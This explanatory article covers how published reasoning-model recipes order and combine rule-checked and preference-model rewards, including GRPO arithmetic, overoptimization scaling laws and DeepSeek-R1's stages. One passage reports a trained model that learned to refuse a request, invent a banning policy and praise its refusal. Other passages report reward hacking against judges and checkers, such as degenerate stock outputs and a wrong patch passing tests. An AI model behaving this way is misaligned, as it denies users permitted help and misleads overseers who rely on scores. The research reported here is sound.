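# The order of rule-checked and preference rewards in published training recipes for reasoning models

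## What are rule-checked rewards and preference-model rewards?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it gives an answer. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A rule-checked reward comes from a program, which might compare a final answer with an answer key or run code against tests. A preference-model reward comes from a second neural network, which developers have trained on judgements of responses to estimate how well people would like a new one. Many published training recipes use both kinds of reward, but they differ in which comes first and whether the two are mixed.

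### From base model to reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model in the same way on selected prompts with good responses, so that it imitates those responses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that both stages give every token the same weight. The only judgement of quality is in the choice of examples, and neither stage trains the model to avoid bad responses.

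Reinforcement learning supplies that push because it scores what the model itself writes. It usually follows SFT, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

In *Lecture 5* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert contrasts two prompts. The first asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and a program can score the response just by checking for 77. The second asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, which has no answer key, so scoring it means judging clarity and completeness. Lambert adds that this clean split is a simplification for teaching and is rare in practice, since developers now mix rewards.

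### Where the scores come from

An answer checker is ordinary software. The model is prompted to put its final answer in a fixed place, usually a box. The checker extracts the answer, standardizes its formatting and tests whether it equals the reference as a string, as a number within some tolerance, or algebraically. This works for competition mathematics and most other questions with a short, known answer.

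When an answer checker errs, it mostly rejects correct answers. For example, a rule that doesn't convert units will reject "3 hours" when the reference answer is "180 minutes". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular mathematics checkers, using labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o as the ground truth. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the checkers passed only about 86% of the correct answers, and 78% on one harder problem set. They passed a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models. Results also depend on a checker's settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically identical rewrites, so two developers who both report "rule-based rewards" may be rewarding noticeably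 different things.

A unit-test checker runs the model's program on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It covers code whose behaviour someone has specified in tests, and its typical error is to accept a wrong program because no test exercises the broken part. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, in which a known-incorrect patch could pass the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. Tests can also reject correct programs. In the same work, tests written by language models were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference repair.

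Building a preference model starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction. Developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it so that the numbers predict the judgements through the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

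Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B. If $r_A$ is higher by 1, the predicted probability that A is preferred is about 73%. If it is higher by 0.01, the probability is 50.25%, which is almost even. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing. Two responses to different prompts can therefore both score 2.3 without being equally good.

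A model can make the judgements instead of people. For R1, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare each pair of responses four times, shuffling their order to cancel any bias towards a position. The company kept only pairs with a clear difference and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the preference model would not just learn that longer is better, which left 66,000 pairs. A preference model is attractive because it can score a response to any prompt. But it does not check responses against a known correct answer, so an appealing wrong answer can score well, and a model trained against it for a long time tends to find such weaknesses.

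A generative judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade a response in words, sometimes with a reference answer or a list of criteria (a rubric). Judges extend grading to responses such as medical advice and science answers too wordy for string rules. Gupta and Joshi count reference-matching judges as "verifiers", alongside programs, and many recipes do the same, but judges and programs make different errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some judges will approve a response that consists of a single colon. In one training run against a judge that tended to approve stock openers, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

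Developers can also use the two in sequence. Huang and colleagues used a small judge model to check only the answers that the rules had rejected, and this raised average accuracy after training from 55.0 to 57.3 across six mathematics benchmarks. When they fine-tuned the judge to be more accurate, the model being trained learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted.

### One training step, with four responses

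GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the algorithm behind many of these recipes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of PPO, the older standard, which needs an extra network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that prediction with an average over several attempts. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, a scorer gives each a reward $r_i$, and the trainer converts the rewards into advantages:

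$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The update makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. A clipping rule limits the incentive to change these probabilities by a large amount at once.

Take four responses, scored first by a checker and then by a preference model on two different occasions:

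| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 |
| Advantage | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | | |
| Preference score, wide gaps | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.118 |
| Advantage | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 | | |
| Preference score, narrow gaps | 2.31 | 2.30 | 2.29 | 2.28 | 2.295 | 0.011 |
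| Advantage | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 | | |

The two sets of preference scores yield identical advantages because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in the size of their gaps. With the wide gaps, the preference model predicts that the best response beats the worst about 95% of the time, compared with 50.75% for the narrow gaps. The narrow gaps may therefore be pure noise, yet they affect training as much as the wide ones.

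A checker can produce only a much weaker version of this effect. If $k$ of $G$ responses are right, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is either 0.433 or 0.5 for a group of four with both right and wrong responses. For groups of eight, *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) puts the distortion within a factor of 1.51. The distortion can be greater in larger groups. In a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, one right answer gives a standard deviation of 0.124, a quarter of the maximum. Prompts that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails therefore get extra weight, a "difficulty bias" that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified. If all the responses are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One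 Number*, put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight on a large set of mathematics problems.

There is some direct evidence that the division hurts with preference scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a preference model on 10,000 user prompts, with and without the division. Dropping it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares responses, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference with 0-or-1 rewards on mathematics. These results come from a single run per setting, so the exact size of the gain is unreliable, but its direction is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

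Most versions of GRPO also include a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the trained model $\pi$, of the log of how much more likely each response has become. If every response the model now writes is twice as likely as before, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. The trainer subtracts β times this divergence from the objective as a penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that a preference model is accurate only near the kind of text it saw in training, and that the penalty keeps the trained model close to such text and its responses varied. The coefficient β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*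 and 0.001 for R1-Zero. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning on mathematics now usually drops the penalty because a rule-checked reward is harder to over-optimize, but the penalty is returning in long tasks with tools.

### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs without building a preference model first. Rafailov and colleagues began with the KL-penalized objective above and used the known form of its best solution, in which the reference model's probability for each response gets multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Turned around, this says that a response's reward equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Compare two responses to the same prompt and that awkward term cancels. So the model's own probabilities can go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the loss

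$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the better response, $y_l$ the worse one, and σ the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each update raises the better response relative to the worse one, and does so more strongly where the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.

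DPO has the same goal in theory as reinforcement learning against a preference model, but the procedure is quite different. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, without scoring the model's current outputs or computing advantages from groups of fresh responses. This takes less compute and makes training more stable, but the pairs become less relevant as the model changes. *DeepSeekMath* gives a hint of how much this matters, using a simpler method that fine-tunes on correct samples. Samples generated once at the start worked about as well as samples from the current model early in training, but the current model's samples gave clearly better results later.

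A recipe that uses DPO does not necessarily rely on anyone's preferences. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments, for example, used a correctness rule to choose the better response in each pair. The term "DPO stage" therefore identifies the training method but not the source of the judgements.

### What counts as a step

Recipes give the length of a stage in steps, but developers choose what counts as a step. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a step is one update of the model on 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 questions. The model generates responses in rounds of 8,192, which the trainer splits into 16 updates. If DeepSeek had counted rounds instead, R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would have been 650. The same ambiguity applies to DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. *RLEP* (2025) describes its set-up as rounds of 512 prompts, each followed by 16 updates.

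In *DeepSeek-R1*, 100 steps produce 51,200 responses. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama experiment, which used 32 prompts per step and 8 responses to each, they produce 25,600. Runs in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) generate 1,152, 2,048 or 3,072 responses per iteration, so 100 iterations can produce 307,200, twelve times the Llama figure. The difference in tokens can be larger still, because the Llama run capped responses at 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero allowed 32,768 and later 65,536.

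Filtering makes even these totals harder to interpret. DAPO discards groups whose responses all get the same reward and samples more prompts until the batch is full, so a step can generate far more text than it trains on. In the *RLEP* runs, this extra sampling raised the time per step from about 220 seconds to about 360 after step 230. Where a recipe discloses all three numbers, multiplying steps by prompts per step and responses per prompt gives a fairer measure of how much training a stage involved.

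## Why would the order of the two rewards matter?

Both rewards change the same network, so training with one can affect the results of training with the other. Their order could therefore matter in four ways. A model can learn to exploit a preference model. A later stage can undo what the model learned in an earlier one. An early stage changes the responses the model produces during later training. And a preference model may inaccurately score responses from a model that reasoning RL has changed.

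### Overoptimization

A preference model imitates people's judgements imperfectly, so beyond some point a higher score no longer means a better response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured where that point lies. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" preference models on the labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy with PPO, and used the gold model to measure the quality of its responses.

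The gold score rose and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α reflects how much real improvement the proxy offers and β how quickly exploitation eats into it. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

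| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 64 | 100 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 8 | 10 | 12.2 |
| Gain in gold score | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

At a KL of 4, a fifth of its value at the peak, the model already has 81% of the maximum gain, so stopping early loses little. Overshooting loses more, and the formula implies that the whole gain is gone once $d$ reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, whatever the values of α and β. In these experiments $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a run that peaked at step 100 would be back to its starting quality around step 270, if the formula holds that far out.

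A KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Retraining the preference model on fresh responses should help more. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, two stages of $d = 4$ with retraining in between give a gain of 3.56 in the example, compared with 1.35 for a single stage of $d = 8$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining slows overoptimization in practice, but that each round helps less than the one before.

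Collecting more comparisons also helps, but only a little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the preference model and $K$ is the KL budget. Doubling the comparisons therefore adds only about 0.69 to the useful KL budget, whether a developer starts with a thousand or a million. The formula fits their experiments well, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons. However, they picked the best of many sampled responses or reweighted the samples instead of training a model. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL for the same gain, so their results can't be used to set a limit on training steps.

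DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate preference model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula also fits DPO and related methods. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure true quality.

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3-series models, which did no long reasoning. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran the closest modern test in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a reasoning model that had already been through post-training, for 200 steps against a preference model alone. Each step used 512 responses, the same number as in DeepSeek-R1. The preference score kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 for clinical counselling and from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 for creative writing.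 By the end, about 60% of counselling replies started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Both tasks are open-ended, so the results show a decline in the kind of quality the preference model was supposed to measure, but not whether mathematics suffered too.

The same experiment suggests another remedy besides a short stage. In a second set of runs, another language model read a sample of responses every five steps and wrote penalties for habits that the preference model seemed to reward. These runs ended at 3.80 and 60.5, above the peaks of the runs without penalties.

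Generative judges can fail in a similar way. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the 2022 design with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and runs of up to 1,200 steps. Every model they trained against judges that gave a score without reasoning first ended up exploiting its judge. Larger judges delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Models trained against reasoning judges kept improving in the gold judge's ratings, but one of them had learned to refuse a request, invent a policy that banned it, and add a note praising the refusal. The gold judge rated these responses highly, so a rising score from a judge not used in training doesn't guarantee quality either.

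A judge's accuracy on a test set does little to predict whether quality will fall as a model trains against it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained 4-billion-parameter models on creative writing with an online form of DPO, in which a judge compares fresh pairs of outputs from the current model. With a judge that reasoned before answering, the model's gold rating peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. With a less accurate judge that answered directly, the rating peaked at 961. Developers therefore have to measure quality during a preference stage to find out how long it can safely run.

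All of this limits how much preference training a developer can do, whether reasoning RL comes before or after it.

### Interference between stages

Training on a new task can degrade older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a rule-checked reward and on chat with a preference model, in both orders. Mathematics training sharply lowered the chat score of a model that had learned chat first, while chat training in the reverse order did less damage to mathematics performance.

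That seems to favour putting preferences last. But the same experiment also showed a second effect, which Cai and colleagues call rigidity, in which training on one task can limit what the model later learns from another. The model that learned mathematics first ended up 9.6 points behind a chat-only model on chat, while the model that learned chat first ended up 1.3 points behind a mathematics-only model on mathematics. So when the preference stage comes last, the model keeps more of what it learns from that stage but may learn less from it in the first place.

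Forgetting is sometimes mild. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) trained models on a sequence of tasks with checkable answers and found only modest losses, because training on later tasks tended to help with earlier ones. Training on all the tasks together still gave a better final result. The tasks all involved reasoning, though, and there is less reason to expect proving an inequality and writing a friendly email to help each other in this way. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that even without a change of task, long training on a single fixed dataset overwrites abilities the model already had. The model learns only from prompts it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and this set of prompts shifts as the model changes.

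Using SFT between reinforcement learning stages and weakening the KL penalty could matter as much as the order of the rewards. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT changes a model's parameters much more than reinforcement learning does and can overwrite what the model learned from reinforcement learning. A round of SFT between two reinforcement learning stages may therefore do more damage than either stage. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) notes that many reasoning recipes reduce or remove the KL penalty, which could make forgetting worse.

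The last training stage affects style especially strongly. A checker gives a clear proof and a garbled one the same reward if both end in the right answer, so reasoning RL doesn't reward the model for keeping a pleasant style it learned earlier. When the preference stage comes last, the model keeps the style it learned there, but it also keeps any bad habits, like the galactic stories, because there is no later stage to remove them.

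### What reasoning RL starts from

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already does some of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model learning to use a search tool. Before SFT, all of the model's queries were malformed. Every attempt failed the format check in the same way, and the reward stayed flat. The model started to learn once its attempts began to differ, with the same reward function.

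This is the basic argument for teaching good form early. It is a weaker argument for teaching *preferences* early, because SFT was enough in that example, and *What Broke & Why* notes that developers often skip preference training when they have a checkable reward. Rules can also teach good form. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for Indian entrance exams whose training began with 300 steps of reinforcement learning on easy questions, to teach the answer format. The reward multiplied a correctness score by a format score. A correct answer got nothing if the explanation after the reasoning was shorter than 100 characters, and lost some reward if the explanation was too small or too large a share of the whole output. This gave the developers some control over readability without a preference model.

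An early preference stage could still offer something that rules and SFT don't. Cai and colleagues found that chat training usually raised the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens, while mathematics training lowered it. A higher-entropy model produces more varied solutions for reasoning RL to select from. They suggest this is why mathematics suffered so little when chat came first. Preference training may also teach some reasoning directly. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where and What to Reward?* that training a base model on chat prompts with a preference model improved its mathematics nearly as much as training it on mathematics with a checker.

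Putting the preference stage first could help or hurt accuracy by changing how much the model writes. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy first rises and then falls as trained models write longer outputs. Preference models often favour longer answers, and Gao and colleagues saw optimized models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. An early preference stage may therefore help a terse model by making it write more, but it may push a model that already rambles past the best length before reasoning RL, which tends to lengthen outputs further.

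### Scoring a model that has changed

A preference model learns from responses that one model wrote, usually the one that came out of SFT. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why this causes problems once training changes the responses. The preference model can't represent people's judgements exactly, so its parameters are fitted to approximate them on the responses in its training data. Different parameters would generally work better for a model that writes different responses, and even unlimited data from the old model wouldn't fix this. Gao and colleagues give the same explanation for most of the fall in their gold scores. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a preference model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

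Ordinary preference training causes this shift gradually, but a long reasoning RL stage can cause much of it before the preference stage begins. Developers normally reset the reference model between stages, which returns the measured KL divergence to zero but leaves the preference model's training data unchanged. A late preference stage that moves the model only a little could therefore still be operating well outside the range where the preference model's scores are meaningful. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise describes preference models as easiest to exploit under this kind of shift, and as having done little to improve performance on hard reasoning problems.

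One remedy is to collect new comparisons from the model after reasoning RL. This removes the initial mismatch but requires more judgements. Ackermann and colleagues propose a method without new judgements, which refits the preference model on the old pairs but gives more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to write. If both responses in a pair have become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times as much. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. It would probably be harder to use after reasoning RL, because the probabilities of long responses can change by enormous factors, which would leave a few pairs with nearly all the weight.

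The mismatch may also be smaller than it looks. Most preference models score only the final response, so a model could reason very differently and still give answers of a familiar kind. But in the experiments by Baldo and colleagues, the reward's effects weren't limited to the final response. Repetitive habits also appeared in the reasoning, which the preference model never scored.

### What each order predicts

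The argument for a brief preference stage at the end rests on both forgetting and overoptimization. Reasoning RL can run for thousands of steps and may spoil the model's style, so it makes sense to fix the style afterwards and stop before the model starts exploiting the preference model's weaknesses. DeepSeek cites reward hacking as its reason for limiting preference rewards this way. If this view is right, chat quality should rise quickly during the final stage while scores on mathematics and code hardly move. If the stage continues, outside measures of quality should eventually fall while the preference score still rises. The same stage placed before reasoning RL should leave less of its benefit in the finished model. To check this, a developer would need to save the model at several points in the stage and test each copy on chat as well as on mathematics and code.

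People who put preference rewards first expect reasoning RL to work better when the model already writes clear and varied responses. Rastogi and colleagues describe NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade as a curriculum of this kind, with general behaviour before specialized reasoning. If they are right, the model will give a mixture of right and wrong answers to more prompts at the start of reasoning RL than a model that has only had SFT, and it will reach a higher final mathematics score with the same amount of training. But if reasoning RL returns chat quality to its level before the preference stage, that stage may have been useful preparation, but the developer will still need another way to make the model pleasant.

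Training on both rewards together avoids long periods in which the model practises only one kind of task. Rastogi and colleagues note that this should reduce forgetting but requires more complicated infrastructure. The tasks can still interfere with each other. When Cai and colleagues mixed chat and mathematics in each batch, the updates for the two often conflicted, and even a mixture with 90% mathematics did not match training on mathematics alone. Long reasoning is still compatible with preference rewards. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found that training a model to reason at length, with rewards from a strong preference model, improved its general chat.

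When one prompt gets both rewards, the recipe also has to combine the scores. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the preference model adds between 0 and 2. A wrong answer with a preference score of 1.8 then beats a right one with a preference score of 0.5, which totals 1.5. *G3PO* (2026) avoids this by ranking responses on correctness first and using the preference score only to order responses within the right and wrong groups. This outperformed tuned weighted sums of the same rewards and limited the damage from exploitation in longer training. If mixing works as its supporters hope, chat and reasoning scores should rise together, with no drop in either at the end. But the model also faces the preference reward for the whole run, so overoptimization should eventually appear on prompts with no correct answer to limit it.

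### Late and short are separate claims

Advice to keep preference training "late and brief" contains two claims, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the other. Overoptimization is a reason to keep the stage short wherever it comes. Reasoning RL tends to erode chat quality, which is a reason to put preference training late, but putting it early can give reasoning RL a good starting point. Distribution shift counts against a late stage only if the developer reuses a preference model trained on older responses. Another reason to keep a late stage short is that it could damage the reasoning the model has just learned.

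To separate the effect of the preference stage's timing from that of its length, a developer would need at least four runs, with a short or a long preference stage before or after the same reasoning RL. If the two short runs did equally well and both long ones did badly, length would matter and timing would not. A published recipe with a brief preference stage at the end is one of those four runs, so its success cannot show whether timing or length helped. The comparison would also need a common measure of "short", such as the number of responses or the KL divergence from the model at the start of the stage, rather than a count of steps.

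## How did DeepSeek-R1 order its rewards?

DeepSeek used preference rewards only briefly, at the end of R1's training. The recipe has four stages: SFT on a few thousand examples (the "cold start"), reasoning RL, SFT on about 800,000 examples, and a second RL stage of 1,700 steps. The first 1,300 of those steps used only rule-checked rewards, and the last 400 added general prompts and preference rewards. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek added technical detail in response to peer reviewers, so later versions of *DeepSeek-R1* describe these stages more fully than the January 2025 preprint.

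### R1-Zero: rules alone

R1-Zero, which had no SFT, shows what rule-checked rewards produce on their own. Its reward was

$$R_{\text{rule}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The format term rewards the model for putting its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. The two terms have equal weight. DeepSeek used no neural reward model here because it had found that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes extra compute and complicates the pipeline.

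R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero was weaker than V3 at chat, with a win rate of 24.7% on AlpacaEval compared with V3's 70.0%. On IF-Eval, where a program checks whether a response obeyed instructions such as a word limit, R1-Zero followed every instruction in 46.6% of prompts and V3 in 86.1%. R1-Zero also switched between languages in its reasoning, and its summaries contained only the final answer.

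### The cold start and the first reasoning RL stage

DeepSeek used examples to improve readability before it tried any new reward. It had R1-Zero generate several solutions to each of a few thousand problems and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. V3 then tidied the reasoning and wrote a summary. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more examples in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly for the product, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging, but concedes that the style may also lead users to trust the model more than they should.

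So people's tastes shaped R1 from its first stage, through the choice of examples. DeepSeek postponed only the preference *reward*.

The reasoning RL stage that followed used the same method and batch size as R1-Zero and ran until results on reasoning tasks stopped improving. DeepSeek added one term to the reward, to stop the model mixing languages:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the reasoning in the target language}}{\text{all words of the reasoning}}$$

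The language-consistency reward turns a human preference into a rule. People like to read reasoning in their own language, and a program can check for this by counting the words in that language. DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model over about 5,000 steps. Language consistency steadily got worse without the reward but held with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems. DeepSeek accepted that loss to keep the output readable.

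GRPO can make a small difference in the language score matter as much as a whole point for correctness. Take four correct responses with language scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.96. With the checker alone, every advantage would be zero. With the language term, the standard deviation is 0.017 and the advantages are +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. The advantages would be the same if the fourth answer had been wrong and all four language scores perfect. On problems the model has mastered, a few foreign words can therefore count as heavily as an error does elsewhere. This may partly explain the small loss on code, though DeepSeek didn't test that.

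DeepSeek doesn't give a step count for this stage, but its cost figures allow a rough estimate. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or about 53 steps an hour. R1's training took about 80 hours on the same number of GPUs, which would be about 4,200 steps at that pace. Subtracting the later stage's 1,700 steps leaves about 2,500. The true number could be quite different, since longer responses slow each step down and the 80 hours may include some SFT.

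### Starting again from the base model

After the first reasoning RL stage converged, DeepSeek used the resulting model to write training data. It sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. Rules could grade most of the answers. For others, DeepSeek used V3 as a generative judge to compare the response with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. About 200,000 more examples, covering writing, factual questions, translation and some software work, came largely from the data DeepSeek had used for V3.

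The SFT data contained 804,745 examples, of which 177,812 (22%) were general. But these averaged 1,420 tokens each, compared with 6,094 for mathematics examples, and made up only about 6% of all tokens. Because SFT weights every token equally, ordinary chat had a fairly small part in this stage.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original base model on these examples, rather than the model that had just finished reasoning RL. The weights of the released R1 therefore never went through the first reasoning RL stage, but were trained on text that stage had produced. This means the usual concern that SFT between two RL stages will overwrite what the first one taught doesn't apply in its usual form. The restart didn't hurt mathematics either, as the AIME score rose from 74.0% before it to 78.1% after it.

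R1's final weights went through SFT, then 1,300 steps of reinforcement learning on rule-checked rewards, then 400 steps on mixed rewards.

### The second reinforcement learning stage

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward for a batch of data in this stage as

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

$$R_{\text{reasoning}} = R_{\text{rule}}, \qquad R_{\text{general}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

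The sum is a little misleading because a single prompt would normally get only one of the two main rewards, plus the language term. Rules score answers to reasoning prompts, and reward models score answers to general ones. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem therefore can't outscore a correct one by earning a higher preference reward, as it could if both rewards applied to the same prompt. DeepSeek trained its later models on all the rewards in one merged stage, but it introduced R1's general reward only after step 1,300.

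DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because it found that higher values in this stage led to incoherent text. Lowering the temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens less often. A token that is ten times as likely as another at temperature 1 becomes 27 times as likely at 0.7. The 16 responses to a prompt therefore tend to be more alike, and a preference model's scores for them tend to be closer together. GRPO then rescales these small gaps to the same spread as larger ones.

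Most other settings carried over from the first stage, where they constrained the model only loosely. The KL coefficient in that stage was 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, so the penalty didn't limit the total change over training. The clipping range was 10, while 0.2 is a common choice. At 10, a token in a good response can become eleven times as likely before clipping removes the incentive to raise its probability further. If these settings stayed the same, the number of steps was the main limit on how far the preference reward could move the model.

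### How much preference training is 400 steps?

DeepSeek doesn't restate the batch size for the second stage. Assuming that it carried over along with most of the other settings, each step used 32 prompts and 16 responses to each:

$$400 \times 32 = 12{,}800 \text{ prompt draws}, \qquad 12{,}800 \times 16 = 204{,}800 \text{ scored responses}$$

The model generated responses in rounds of 8,192, so this is 25 rounds, or 3.8% of the number of responses in R1-Zero's training.

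Both totals are upper limits for the preference reward, because the last 400 steps combined general prompts with reasoning prompts, in proportions that DeepSeek doesn't disclose. The data table offers one possible guess:

| Prompts | Number | Required output | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26K | A number, expression or equation | Match with a reference answer |
| Code | 17K | A program or a repair | Tests |
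| STEM | 22K | One of four to eight options | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15K | An option or a number | Automatic check |
| General | 66K | An open-ended response | Reward models |

If DeepSeek drew prompts in proportion to these numbers, 45% of the draws were general prompts, or about 5,800 draws and 93,000 responses. Even at the upper limit of 12,800 draws, training would have covered fewer than one in five of the general prompts.

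The table and the text around it differ in two places. The table lists 17,000 code prompts, covering both algorithm problems and bug fixing, but the text gives 17,000 algorithm problems plus 8,000 bug-fixing problems. The table lists 66,000 general prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness together, but the text gives 66,000 for helpfulness and another 12,000 for harmlessness. The total is 146,000 prompts in the table and 166,000 in the text. The table also gives the output type of the general data as "ranked responses", which would suit the training data of a preference model better than prompts for reinforcement learning. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs, so the same prompts may have been used for both that model and reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek doesn't say so.

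DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the reasoning data because their correctness is hard to determine. In the multiple-choice STEM set, a model that guesses at random still earns the reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time, whatever its reasoning.

### The helpfulness and safety models

Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness data or the safety data, and only the reward model for that dataset scored the responses.

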